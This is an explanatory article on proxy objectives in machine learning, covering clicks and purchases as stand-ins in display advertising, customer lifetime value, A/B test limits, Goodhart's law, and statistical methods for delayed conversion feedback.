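# Proxy objectives in machine learning: short-term measures and long-term goals

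## What a proxy objective is and why learning systems use one

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that engineers train or tune a machine learning system to maximise in place of the outcome its owner wants. In online advertising, for example, the advertiser wants customers who stay for years, but the system that chooses the ads can count clicks by the end of the day, so it chooses the ads most likely to get clicks. Social media feeds, lenders and chat assistants use proxy objectives too. The proxy often serves the owner well, but sometimes the system steadily improves the measured quantity while the outcome the owner wanted does not improve or gets worse.

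A model is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. Suppose a model uses facts about a user and an ad to predict the chance that the user will click. Engineers train it on millions of past ad views, each labeled with whether the user clicked. An algorithm compares each prediction with its label and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds the predictions become good, and the system then shows each user the ad with the highest predicted chance of a click. Because the labels record only whether users clicked, the training would not account for it if half of the people who clicked felt tricked and never came back.

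The *target* is the outcome the system's owner wants, such as a customer who keeps paying or a loan repaid in full. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. It becomes a *proxy objective* when people train or tune a system to maximise it, rather than just monitoring it themselves. The definition includes tuning because a team that experiments with changes to a website and keeps whichever ones raise clicks is maximising clicks by hand, even if no model has clicks in its training data. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year.

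### Why the target is out of reach

Some targets are too rare to learn from. A travel site's goal is bookings, but most visits end without one. Sigerson and colleagues give bookings as a clear example of an event so infrequent that a platform needs other signs that a user intends to buy. Small counts are also noisy. If 1,000 ad views bring 5 purchases on average, chance will typically move that count by about 2.2 (the square root of 5) in either direction, or 45%. The same views might bring 50 clicks, and chance will typically move that count by about 7, or 14%. An advertiser would need ten times as many views to measure the purchase rate as precisely as the click rate.

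Other targets take a long time to observe. A lender that grants a five-year loan has to wait five years to learn whether the borrower repaid all of it. In the meantime, it keeps making loans using a model trained without that outcome. Lenders therefore use payments missed in the first few months as a proxy, since they can observe these much sooner.

Some targets cannot be observed at all. A magazine knows when a subscriber cancels, but a shop cannot tell when a customer has decided never to return, because for a long while that customer looks exactly like one who will be back next month. *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting* (Fader and Hardie, 2010) distinguishes contractual businesses, which observe the loss of a customer, from noncontractual ones, which don't. Since the shop can't observe the loss, it has to use something it can observe, such as the number of days since the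 last purchase.

### A worked example: customer lifetime value

Customer lifetime value (CLV) is a target with all of these problems. It is the discounted sum of the profit a customer brings over the whole relationship. "Discounted" means that money due later counts for less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in one year is worth 1/1.1, or about 91 cents, today. Marketing Dictionary's *Customer Lifetime Value* notes that firms care about the figure because it sets an upper limit on what they should spend to win the customer.

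The simplest version has three ingredients. A customer brings a constant margin *m* at the start of each year, stays from one year to the next with constant probability *r* (the retention rate), and the firm discounts at rate *d*. The first payment is certain. The second comes with probability *r* and counts for 1/(1+*d*) of its face value, the third comes with probability *r*² and counts for 1/(1+*d*)², and so on without end:

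CLV = m + m·r/(1+d) + m·r²/(1+d)² + …

Each term equals the one before it times r/(1+d). For a series like that, the sum is the first term divided by one minus the ratio, which simplifies to

**CLV = m(1 + d) / (1 + d − r)**

The textbook chapter *Customer Lifetime Value* calls the factor (1+d)/(1+d−r) the margin multiple. With retention of 0.8 and a discount rate of 0.1 it comes to about 3.67, so the customer is worth roughly three and two-thirds years of margin. (Many textbooks put m·r/(1+d−r) instead. That version, which Marketing Dictionary gives, assumes that the first margin arrives at the end of the first year and only if the customer stays. The two results differ by exactly *m*.)

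Suppose two ads promote the same subscription, which brings in $100 a year per customer. For simplicity, serving a customer costs nothing, so revenue equals margin. The discount rate is 10%. Ad A attracts more people, but those who come through Ad B stay longer.

| Per 1,000 ad views | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 40 |
| New customers | 5 | 4 |
| First-year revenue | $500 | $400 |
| Yearly retention | 0.6 | 0.8 |
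| Lifetime value per customer | $220 | about $367 |
| Total lifetime value | $1,100 | about $1,467 |

A system that maximises clicks, purchases or first-year revenue will show Ad A, although each of these proxies seems closer to the target than the one before. The ads differ in retention, and none of the proxies contains any information about it. Ad B does better on the target if its customers stay with a probability above 0.7.

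The firm could wait for the actual payments, but it would take three years from when the customers signed up for Ad B to overtake Ad A. Ad A's discounted total is still higher after the third annual payment, at about $921 to $902, and Ad B moves ahead only with the fourth.

The formula has its own weakness, because it assumes a constant retention rate. *Exploring the Distribution of Customer Lifetime Value (in Contractual Settings)* (Fader and Hardie, 2017) describes a company that signs up 1,000 customers and has 631 left in the second year, then 468, 382 and 326. The yearly retention rate climbs from 0.631 to 0.853. This can happen without anyone becoming more loyal, because customers who were always likely to leave do so early, and steadier customers make up a growing share of those who remain. At $100 a year and a 10% discount rate, the first five years are worth $247 per customer, and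 a model that accounts for this change in the mix of customers estimates the lifetime value at $362. The constant-retention formula, using the first year's rate of 0.631, gives only about $235, which is less than the value of the first five years alone.

The error can be large for a whole firm. In their earlier paper, Fader and Hardie used a single average retention rate to value an invented customer base of 26,569 people at $4.9 million. When they allowed for differences between customers, the value was $7.9 million, so the first figure was 38% too low. Both examples are stylised, but they matter for proposals to solve the proxy problem by training on lifetime value directly. Lifetime value is always a forecast when the decision is made, so a system that maximises the forecast is maximising another proxy, though probably a better one than clicks.

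### A/B tests and how long they last

Companies mostly find out whether a change helps by running an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a service and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine at large technology companies. A team builds an idea, tries it on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks, and presents promising results at a meeting to decide whether everyone gets the new version.

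Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, report that tests typically last from three days to three months, depending on the business. Social media platforms can sometimes finish in under a week, while travel sites need much longer. They also cite an earlier account of practice at 13 organisations, where most tests ran for two weeks or less. The workshop participants agreed unanimously that platforms prioritise long-term outcomes and that tests long enough to observe them would be infeasible.

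Learning systems use proxies partly because decisions are due before the long-term results are known. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) observes that decision-makers care about the health of the business months ahead but want to decide within a couple of weeks. The paper uses the first 20 days of a test at the delivery platform DoorDash to predict its effect on day 55. That counts as long-term in this line of work, though Ad B needed three years to pull ahead.

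Size is the less obvious obstacle. A subscription service can see at the end of a test which members have stayed, so here the target, or at least a piece of it, is neither late nor hidden. But as Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains, most product changes, such as a tweak to the recommendations, have effects on retention so small that only very large tests can detect them. (The "north star" is industry language for the metric that directly measures business success.) The standard formula for the number of users each group needs is

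n = 2(z + 0.84)²ω / τ²

where τ is the size of the true effect, ω is the variance of the outcome between users, *z* is the threshold for calling a result significant, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose 90% of members normally stay and a change lifts that to 90.1%. With the threshold Chou uses in simulations, z = 1.645, the test needs about 1.1 million users in each group. Since τ enters as a square, an effect half as large would need four times as many. Users in one test may also be unavailable to another, so a company with thousands of ideas to try cannot give each of them a crowd like that.

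Teams use engagement, meaning how much people click, watch or read, in place of retention because it responds more strongly to small changes. But when Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, the more sensitive metrics tended to be less closely correlated with the long-term north star metric. The north star's short-term value was the least sensitive of all the metrics and the most closely correlated with its long-term value. By combining metrics, they found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction. Even so, a team that picks a metric purely for quick, clear results will tend to pick one that tracks its long-term goal less closely.

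Longer tests help, and Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some single-feature tests for three months or more. But long tests take engineering time, and if the new version is better, some users go without it for months. Teams also often keep changing the feature during the test, so the final result reflects a series of versions rather than the one they intend to launch. Another approach is to predict the long-run outcome from several early signals, a method called a surrogate index.

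### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In a 1975 article on the United Kingdom's experience, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern seen in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on audits of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. Here "target" means the number people have to hit, which corresponds to the proxy objective, not the outcome the owner wants. At about the same time as Goodhart, the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law, which says that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt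 the indicator and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell's example was school tests, which can fairly indicate achievement under normal teaching but lose that value when scores become the goal of the teaching.

A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave a modern example. A team finds that, in its past experiments, changes that raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. To raise day-7 engagement, the team then decides to send users a notification every seven days. This may well work, but the earlier correlation came from changes that people liked enough to keep using the service, and a well-timed notification doesn't give them that reason to stay.

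### When a proxy misleads

Using a proxy is not itself a mistake. Without one, a company would have to wait years to make each decision or guess, and proxies seem to indicate the right direction most of the time. The ad example is a *sign reversal*, a change that looks good in the short run and does harm in the long run, or the other way round. Most participants in the workshop did not consider these a common concern, and they thought the literature exaggerates them because reversals make more interesting papers. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a 2012 paper from Microsoft, whose researchers found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

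That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public data on how effects develop over time are scarce. The long tests that exist are also not a representative sample, because teams usually stop an ordinary test early if its effect is very large, especially if it is obviously harmful. An effect can also keep its sign but shrink or grow enough to change the decision. The reversals that participants knew of were concentrated in changes to the quality or relevance of content, in games that extract more money from their players, and in pricing. So the useful question about a proxy objective is when it misleads and by how much.

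## Display advertising: clicks as a stand-in for purchases

Display ads are the banners and pictures that websites show alongside their own content. Automated auctions sell much of this space while the page is loading, so a company that bids for advertisers has to judge very quickly who is worth showing an ad to. The advertiser usually wants a *conversion*, an action such as a purchase or a sign-up. But conversions are rare, and the industry has long used clicks instead to choose who sees an ad and to decide whether a campaign worked.

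Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising* (published in the journal *Big Data* in 2015), tested whether clicks are a good stand-in for purchases. They studied 58 campaigns from 2011 for well-known brands in industries from airlines to shoes. Although they had picked campaigns with comparatively high purchase rates, almost half had fewer than one purchase per million impressions (showings of an ad), and none had more than one per thousand. At these rates, a firm might have to show tens or hundreds of millions of ads to get just 100 purchases to train a model on.

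### Three models for each campaign

For each campaign, the researchers showed ads to between 100,000 and 4 million randomly chosen web browsers, each roughly corresponding to one person. The ad firm could recognise these browsers by their cookies (small identifying files). The firm normally shows ads to people its models already favour, so its records contain little about how anyone else would respond. Choosing browsers at random avoids that problem. The researchers then recorded whether each browser's user clicked on the ad, visited certain pages on the brand's website, or bought something within seven days.

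For each campaign, the researchers trained three models that differed only in what they learned to predict: clicks, site visits or purchases. All three used the same statistical method and the same facts about each browser, such as its connection speed, its operating system and which of 100 popular websites it had visited. The researchers then scored each model on how well it identified buyers among browsers it had not trained on.

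The researchers used two scores, AUC and lift. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5. Lift is the number of purchases among the 20% of browsers that the model ranked highest, divided by the number expected in a random 20%. If a campaign had 100 purchases, a random 20% of the browsers would contain about 20 of them, so a model with 30 in its top 20% would have a lift of 1.5.

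The click-trained models had a mean AUC of 0.49, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The purchase-trained models averaged 0.53, which isn't impressive but is better than chance. The models trained on site visits did best, and their advantage over the purchase-trained ones was too consistent across campaigns to be luck (p = 0.001). The average lifts have the same order:

| Facts available to the model | Trained on clicks | Trained on site visits | Trained on purchases |
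|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (cookie age, connection speed and so on) | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Basic plus operating system and browser type | 0.80 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| All of these plus browsing history | 0.91 | 1.61 | 1.21 |

With the full set of facts, then, the top fifth of the ranking would contain about 18 of every 100 buyers if the model had trained on clicks, 24 if it had trained on purchases and 32 if it had trained on site visits. (The paper's running text gives the purchase-trained lift as 1.15 instead of 1.21, which leaves the order unchanged.)

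In 42 of the 58 campaigns, nobody who clicked bought anything, though with so few clicks and purchases that could happen by chance. Dalessandro and colleagues suggest several reasons why clicks were such a poor stand-in for purchases, but they tested none of them. A small group of people produces a large share of all clicks. Some clicks come from fraudsters, who don't buy. The industry had also spent years paying for clicks and choosing ads by click rate, which favours ads that flash or promise a prize. Such ads may attract people who have no interest in the product. If so, clicks were a poor proxy partly because advertisers had been maximising them.

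### How a proxy can beat the target

A model trained to predict site visits can find buyers better than one trained to predict purchases, because site visits are much more common. A trained model can go wrong in two ways. *Variance* is error from having too little data. A model that learns from ten purchases will pick up accidental features of those ten people, and another ten would have produced a quite different model. *Bias* is error that remains however much data there is, and a proxy introduces it because the people who do the proxy action are not exactly the people who buy. Training on a common proxy instead of purchases therefore adds some bias but greatly reduces variance.

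A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between measuring purchases and measuring site visits. Suppose a firm shows a million ads to each of two groups to learn which is better to advertise to. Group 1's true purchase rate is 6 per million ads and Group 2's is 4, but the actual counts vary so much that Group 1 fails to record more purchases nearly a third of the time. Suppose also that the true visit rates are 500 and 450 per million. Visits understate the difference between the groups, since Group 1 is only 11% more likely to visit but 50% more likely to buy. Even so, Group 1 fails to record more visits only about 5% of the time. With a hundred million ads per group, purchases would rank the groups correctly almost every time and would also show the size of the difference, which visits would still understate.

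Even a proxy that occurs often can favor the wrong choice. If Group 2 clicked more often than Group 1 but bought less often, more click data would only make the firm more confident in choosing the wrong group.

The campaign results fit this account fairly well. Site visits did better than purchases as a training label mostly in campaigns with few purchases. In the four campaigns with hundreds of purchases, neither label seemed to do better, although four campaigns are too few to settle it. The AUCs of the click-trained models moved closer to 0.5 as the number of purchases available for scoring rose, so the campaigns where clicks had seemed to work were probably flukes. A firm can find out how biased a proxy is only by checking it against real purchases, as this study did.

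It is less clear how far the results extend beyond these campaigns. The data are from 2011 and from one advertising firm, m6d, whose research group included all four authors. The firm sold ad targeting, so it had a commercial interest in showing that targeting could work without clicks. The study left out browsers whose owners often delete their cookies, and products that people buy only in shops. If the ads really had been designed to attract clicks, clicks on other ads might be more informative. I would trust the comparison between labels more than the exact lifts, because all three models were tested on the same people and ads and scored in the same way.

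The seven-day window imposes a different limit, which better prediction would not remove. In the earlier subscription example, even a model that predicted purchases perfectly would choose Ad A, although Ad B's buyers stay longer.

### Purchases that would have happened anyway

A purchase is also a proxy for a more basic reason, which is that the buyer might have bought without the ad. What the advertiser gains from showing an ad is the *incremental* effect, the change in the probability of a purchase. For a person with known characteristics *x*, it is

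**Pr(purchase | x, ad shown) − Pr(purchase | x, no ad shown)**

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that regular customers buy 5% of the time if they see an ad and 4.9% of the time if they don't, while for newcomers the figures are 1% and 0.4%. Ten thousand ads shown to regular customers will precede 500 purchases but cause only 10. The same number shown to newcomers will precede 100 and cause 60. A system that maximises purchases after an ad will choose the regular customers.

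Clicks can't be used to estimate this difference because someone who never saw the ad cannot have clicked on it. The click-based estimate of the second term is always zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Site visits avoid this problem, since people visit a brand's site with or without an ad. Dalessandro and colleagues therefore argue that visits should be a good proxy for incremental purchases too. They present no results for people who saw no ad, and mention only less rigorous studies of their own that suggested the same thing. Visits may still be a poor proxy, because the difference is usually much smaller than either probability, and modest errors in the two estimates can be larger than the difference itself.

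The reliable way to measure the second term is to withhold the ad from a random group. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments on eBay's search ads, the paid links that appear with search results. The true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had estimated. Ads on searches for the brand's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because someone who searches for "eBay" already intends to visit the site and can use the unpaid link. On other searches, the ads influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on ads for frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not affect, and the average return was negative.

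The problem also occurs outside search, but search is an extreme case because a search shows what the person already intends to do, whereas people mostly use social networks to browse.

Experiments also require the advertiser to withhold ads from some of the people it wants to reach. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer try to get more use out of a limited number of experiments. They use the measured effects of past experiments as training labels to predict the effects of campaigns that had no control group.

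The data come from 998 experiments that US advertisers started on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's wider ad network between November 2019 and March 2020. Many experiments tracked several outcomes, such as page views, additions to a shopping basket and purchases, so there are 2,226 measured effects. The model predicts the number of extra conversions per dollar. Its inputs include the campaign's settings, the average outcome among people eligible to see the ads, and the number of last-click conversions, which the industry credits to an ad because the person clicked on it within a set period, commonly seven days.

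The researchers score predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming the average effect for every campaign. Assuming the ads caused all seven-day last-click conversions gives an R² of 0.19, while the full model reaches 0.88. On average, the last-click counts were 1.33 times the true effect. In travel they were twice the true effect, so about half of the last-click conversions there would have happened without the ads.

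Even so, the last-click counts were very useful to the model. Its R² was only 0.46 without them, and adding the seven-day count alone raised it to 0.85. The counts put campaigns in nearly the right order but exaggerated their effects by different amounts, which the model learned to correct. This is consistent with the finding that clicks are useless for finding buyers, because last-click counts exclude clicks that weren't followed by a conversion, and because the task here was to predict the effect of a whole campaign, not to choose who should see it.

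The correction makes advertisers less likely to misjudge a campaign. Suppose an advertiser considers a campaign a success if it does better than the typical campaign of its kind. For outcomes such as purchases, judgments based on the last-click count disagreed with the experiment in about 19% of cases, compared with about 12% for the model. Most of the last-click errors classified failures as successes, the kind of error that leads advertisers to keep spending on ads that do little.

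The model predicts less accurately for unfamiliar campaigns. For advertisers absent from the training data, R² fell to 0.72. A model trained on 2019 campaigns had an R² of 0.60 on 2020 campaigns, compared with 0.81 for one trained on other 2020 campaigns, so a platform would have to keep running new experiments. The main R² may also be slightly too high, because the average outcome among eligible users is both an input to the model and used to calculate the true effect. Gordon and colleagues think this matters little, since the median experiment included 7.4 million people. One of the three researchers works at Meta, and the other two hold appointments at Amazon, whose advertising business uses a version of the method. They warn that the results may not apply to other platforms, especially search.

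### What advertisers can ask platforms to maximise

Advertisers can still buy clicks. Meta's *Ad Set*, a technical reference updated in November 2026, lists link clicks both as a goal for the delivery system and as an event advertisers can pay for. It also lists a setting for incremental attribution. According to Meta documentation quoted by Social Media Today, the system then tries to maximise incremental conversions, using models that predict whether an ad caused each conversion. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the feature reached an annual rate of several billion dollars within seven months of its launch. This shows demand from advertisers but doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are.

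Google's value-based bidding accounts for how much a customer is worth. The advertiser attaches a value to each conversion, and the system bids to maximise the total. Google's *Value-based bidding best practices* says the value can be revenue, profit, a score for the quality of a sales lead or predicted lifetime value. It recommends "proxy values" where an exact value is hard to determine. It also tells advertisers to pick a goal with a fairly short delay and at least 15 conversions a month. Clicks were attractive for similar reasons, because they arrive quickly and in large numbers. As a success story, the guide describes a Mexican bank that increased credit card bookings by 27% and cut the cost of each by 7%. Those figures do not measure how much the new cardholders were worth later.

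Google also lets advertisers bid more for certain kinds of customer, and it expanded these options in April 2025, according to PPC Land (2025). Google's *About customer lifecycle goals* describes modes that favour new customers, new customers likely to be especially valuable, or customers who have stopped buying. The advertiser decides who counts as valuable. Google's *Activate customer lifecycle goals* suggests starting with a value for new customers that is twice that of regular ones, then adjusting it. The extra value appears in a column named "New Customer lifetime value", although it may be only this rule of thumb.

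Meta's version comes closer to the target because advertisers can have the system look for people with a high predicted lifetime value, as described in Meta's *Integration Guidance* (updated July 2026). The advertiser makes the prediction with its own model and sends it to Meta within seven days of reporting the conversion, such as a purchase or the start of a free trial. The predictions must take at least five different values, with the highest at least three times the lowest, so that they differ enough for the system to learn from them. The advertiser also needs at least 100 conversions a week attributed to Meta's ads for four weeks. At one purchase per million impressions, a rate that almost half of the 2011 campaigns failed to reach, 100 purchases a week would take 100 million weekly impressions. An advertiser with few sales may therefore have to use an earlier and more common event.

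This setting could favour Ad B over Ad A, but only if the advertiser's model can predict within a week that Ad B's customers will stay longer. It also doesn't show that the ad won those customers, since they may have been about to sign up anyway. Meta requires the advertiser to have validated its model "in some way", and recommends comparing the new campaign with an existing one. However, the results column Meta tells advertisers to use adds up the same predictions the system was maximising. If the model overrates a certain kind of customer, the system will find more of them and the reported return will rise. The advertiser will discover the mistake only by checking, months or years later, what those customers spent.

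## Advertising conversions that arrive late

Even an advertiser who cares only about the first purchase has to wait for it. A website can record a click within seconds of showing an ad, but the sale, if there is one, takes hours or days (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017, *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*). Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, puts the longest delays at about a month. Researchers call this *delayed feedback* because the outcome arrives long after the decision the system must learn from.

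The model usually predicts the probability that someone who has just clicked an ad will buy. The higher the prediction, the more the system bids to show the ad to similar people. If the predictions are too low, the advertiser loses auctions it should have won.

### Fresh data or correct labels

Suppose an ad firm counts purchases up to 30 days after a click. If its engineers wait 30 days before training on each click, every label is correct, but the model's newest training data are a month old, and campaigns, prices and audiences may have changed. If they train on each click immediately, the data are current, but they label everyone who buys later as a non-buyer. A label that marks an outcome as absent because it has not happened yet is *provisional*.

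Imagine that 1,000 people click on an ad and 100 of them will eventually buy, a true conversion rate of 10%. The delay averages five days and follows an exponential distribution, which means that a buyer who hasn't bought yet is always equally likely to do so in the next hour, however much time has passed. The share of buyers who have bought within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−t/5), or about 33% after two days. A model trained at that point would learn a conversion rate of 3.3%, a third of the true one. The other 967 clicks would carry negative labels, and 67 of those labels would be wrong. The chance that a click without a purchase after two days will still lead to one is therefore

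**(0.10 × 0.67) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.33) ≈ 6.9%**

If every ad had the same delays, the model would underestimate all their conversion rates by the same proportion and still rank the ads correctly. But suppose a second ad has a true conversion rate of 6% and an average delay of one day. After two days, 5.2% of its clicks have converted, compared with 3.3% for the better ad, so the model will rank the worse ad higher.

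Waiting also has a downside, which can be large in fast-moving ad systems. Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, report that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, measured the effect of waiting with data from the Chinese shopping app Taobao. They compared a model updated daily with complete labels against nine methods that learned continuously from provisional labels and then corrected for the errors. They measured how much each approach closed the gap in AUC between a model that never updates and a hypothetical one that receives the true labels immediately. Waiting for complete labels closed 47% of the gap, while the continuous methods closed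 between 64% and 77%. They also tested five waiting times before their own method assigned a provisional label, and the best was 0.05 days, or 72 minutes.

A second Taobao study, *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), predicted how much money a buyer would spend within seven days of a click. A model that waited for the full seven days had an AUC of 0.8055, compared with 0.8165 for one that trained on each purchase as it happened, without any correction. But the model that waited was slightly better at predicting the amount, coming within 20% of the true figure in 25.6% of cases, compared with 25.0% for the other. In this test, old data harmed the ranking more than incomplete data did, but incomplete data did more harm to the predicted amounts. An advertiser that bids according to predicted value needs both the ranking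 and the amounts to be accurate.

### Modelling whether and when

Chapelle's solution was to fit two models together. The first estimates the probability *p* that a click will ever lead to a purchase, using logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of facts about the click into a probability. The second estimates the rate λ at which eventual buyers buy, so their average delay is 1/λ. In the example, *p* is 0.10 and λ is 0.2 per day. Both values depend on the facts about the click, so the model can learn, for instance, that people take longer to buy flights than pizzas.

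An algorithm fits the models by searching for the parameters that maximize the likelihood of the observed data. Each click contributes one factor to the likelihood, and that factor depends on whether a purchase has arrived.

If a click converted after *d* days, the person had to be a buyer, which has probability *p*, and had to buy after that particular delay, which has probability density λe^(−λd). The factor is

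**p · λe^(−λd)**

If a click has not converted after *a* days, there are two possibilities. The person may never buy, with probability 1 − p, or may be a buyer who has not bought yet, with probability p·e^(−λa). The factor is the sum of the two:

**1 − p + p·e^(−λa)**

The likelihood is the product of these factors over all clicks. In practice the algorithm maximises its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

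**Σ [log p + log λ − λd] + Σ log[1 − p + p·e^(−λa)]**

with the left-hand sum over converted clicks and the right-hand sum over unconverted ones.

The factor for unconverted clicks solves the labelling problem. When a click has just happened, *a* is zero and the factor equals 1 for any *p*, so the click has no effect on the estimated conversion rate. As *a* grows, the factor approaches 1 − p, the factor for someone who will certainly never buy. Between these extremes, the click counts as a partial negative. The table shows this for the example, and its last column compares how strongly an unconverted click lowers the estimate of *p* with how strongly a confirmed non-buyer does.

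| Days since the click | Buyers so far, out of 100 | Chance that an unconverted click will still convert | Weight as a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 33 | 6.9% | 31% |
| 10 | 86 | 1.5% | 85% |
| 30 | almost 100 | 0.03% | almost 100% |

A conversion rate of 3.3% after two days could mean that 10% of people buy slowly or that 3.3% buy quickly. The model can distinguish these because it also uses the delays between older clicks and the purchases that followed. If purchases keep arriving five or ten days after the click, the buyers are slow.

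Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, note that the model is slow to fit and that its likelihood is not convex, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. They add that nobody knew how well the method worked when delays were not exponential. Their alternative, which takes less computation, fits an ordinary model to the provisional labels, estimates the delays separately, and uses those estimates to scale up the conversion probabilities.

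A more basic difficulty is that the method assumes the true conversion probability for a given kind of click is constant over time. If that were strictly true, old data would be as good as new, and engineers could wait for late conversions to arrive. Firms can refit the model often so that the assumption has to hold for only a few weeks, but this is expensive. Ktena and colleagues add that a firm would have to store repeated snapshots of its data to track how long each click had gone without a conversion.

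### Twitter's correction

Ktena and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither snapshots nor a model of the delay. They were predicting clicks on video ads, not purchases, so the delay ran from showing an ad to the click, typically minutes or hours. They added every ad view to the training data immediately as a negative example, then added it again as a positive if the user later clicked.

Suppose that users click on 10% of 1,000 ad views. The training data will eventually contain 1,000 negatives, one for each view, and 100 positives. The share of positives is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, instead of 10%. In general, if the true rate is *p*, each view adds one negative and on average *p* positives, so the observed rate *b* is

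**b = p / (1 + p)**

Multiplying both sides by 1 + p gives b + bp = p, so b = p(1 − b), and therefore

**p = b / (1 − b)**

Engineers can train an ordinary model on these data and then apply this formula to its predictions, a method Ktena and colleagues call *fake negative calibration*. They can also make the correction during training with the *fake negative weighted loss*. (A loss is the formula that scores a model's errors during training.) Each negative counts as only 1 − *p* of an example, so the 1,000 negatives have a total weight of 900, and the 100 positives make up 10% of the total. The true *p* is unknown, so the algorithm uses the model's current prediction instead. Ktena and colleagues show that the training steps still push the prediction towards *p*. They multiply both weights by 1 + *p* in their main text and derive the simpler version in a supplement. With a *positive-unlabeled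 loss*, each time a positive arrives, the algorithm also takes a step that reverses the effect of the earlier false negative.

The correction is tiny for rare outcomes. If *p* is 1%, *b* is 0.99%. But clicks seem to have been common in Twitter's main offline test, where the reported errors are about what one would expect if a third of the examples were positive. At that rate, an uncorrected model would predict 25% instead of 33%.

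Twitter used live traffic to compare three methods that correct for false negatives with log loss, the standard loss for predicting probabilities, which does not correct for them. The results below are scaled so that log loss scores 100.

| Training method | Revenue per 1,000 ad requests | Monetized click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 100 | 100 |
| Positive-unlabeled loss | 137 | 119 |
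| Fake negative weighted loss | 155 | 123 |
| Fake negative calibration | 154 | 123 |

The model with the positive-unlabeled loss became unstable within two days, so its figures cover only the period before then. Twitter's blog post about the experiment attributes the figure of 137 to the delayed feedback loss, which is Chapelle's method, but this appears to be a mistake, since both the paper and Twitter's conference poster (2019) attribute it to the positive-unlabeled loss. Twitter tested Chapelle's method only on past data, where it reduced the error by 12.1% relative to always predicting the average click rate. Log loss reduced the error by 7.8% and the weighted loss by 13.5%.

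The 55% rise in revenue probably overstates what Twitter gained in normal operation. The experiment ran for one week, with each method serving 1% of traffic, and ignored advertisers' budgets. Normally, advertisers stop buying ads once their budgets run out. Ktena and colleagues also caution that revenue per request can rise because the system shows more ads, which may put users off in the long run. The higher click rate is some evidence that the ads were better chosen as well. Twitter later used the weighted loss throughout its ad system.

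The supplement compares the correction with waiting for labels. With log loss, the model reduced the error by 8.0% after a one-hour wait and by 11.2% after a nine-hour wait. With the weighted loss and no wait, it reduced the error by 11.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more accurate labels. Nine hours would be too short for most firms that predict purchases, since their outcomes take days or weeks.

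The correction is also weaker when delays are longer, because it works only when positives from older examples balance the new negatives. Suppose a new campaign receives 1,000 clicks on its first day, with the same 10% conversion rate and five-day average delay as before. After two days the training data contain 1,000 negatives and 33 positives, so *b* is 33/1,033. The formula b/(1 − b) then gives 3.3%, which is the share of people who have bought so far. It removes the double counting but does not account for the 67 purchases still to come. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that the false negatives affect the model before the positives do, and suggest adding weights that depend on time.

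### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Chapelle's data, which the advertising company Criteo released, have become a standard test for methods of this kind. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with ten others on these data and on an industrial dataset of 174 million ad clicks. In both tests, the models predicted purchases within 30 days. The scores below show how much each method narrowed the AUC gap between an uncorrected model trained on provisional labels and a model trained on the true labels, which is impossible in practice.

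FSIW (2020) gives examples different weights to compensate for missing conversions. The method in *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the model's parameters would have differed if each label that turned from negative to positive had been positive from the start. It then adjusts the parameters without retraining the model. MISS (2024) combines predictions based on several waiting times.

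| Method | Criteo data | Industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's model (2014) | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| FSIW (2020) | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| Influence functions (2025) | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| MISS (2024) | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| TWICE (2026) | 81.8% | 72.7% |

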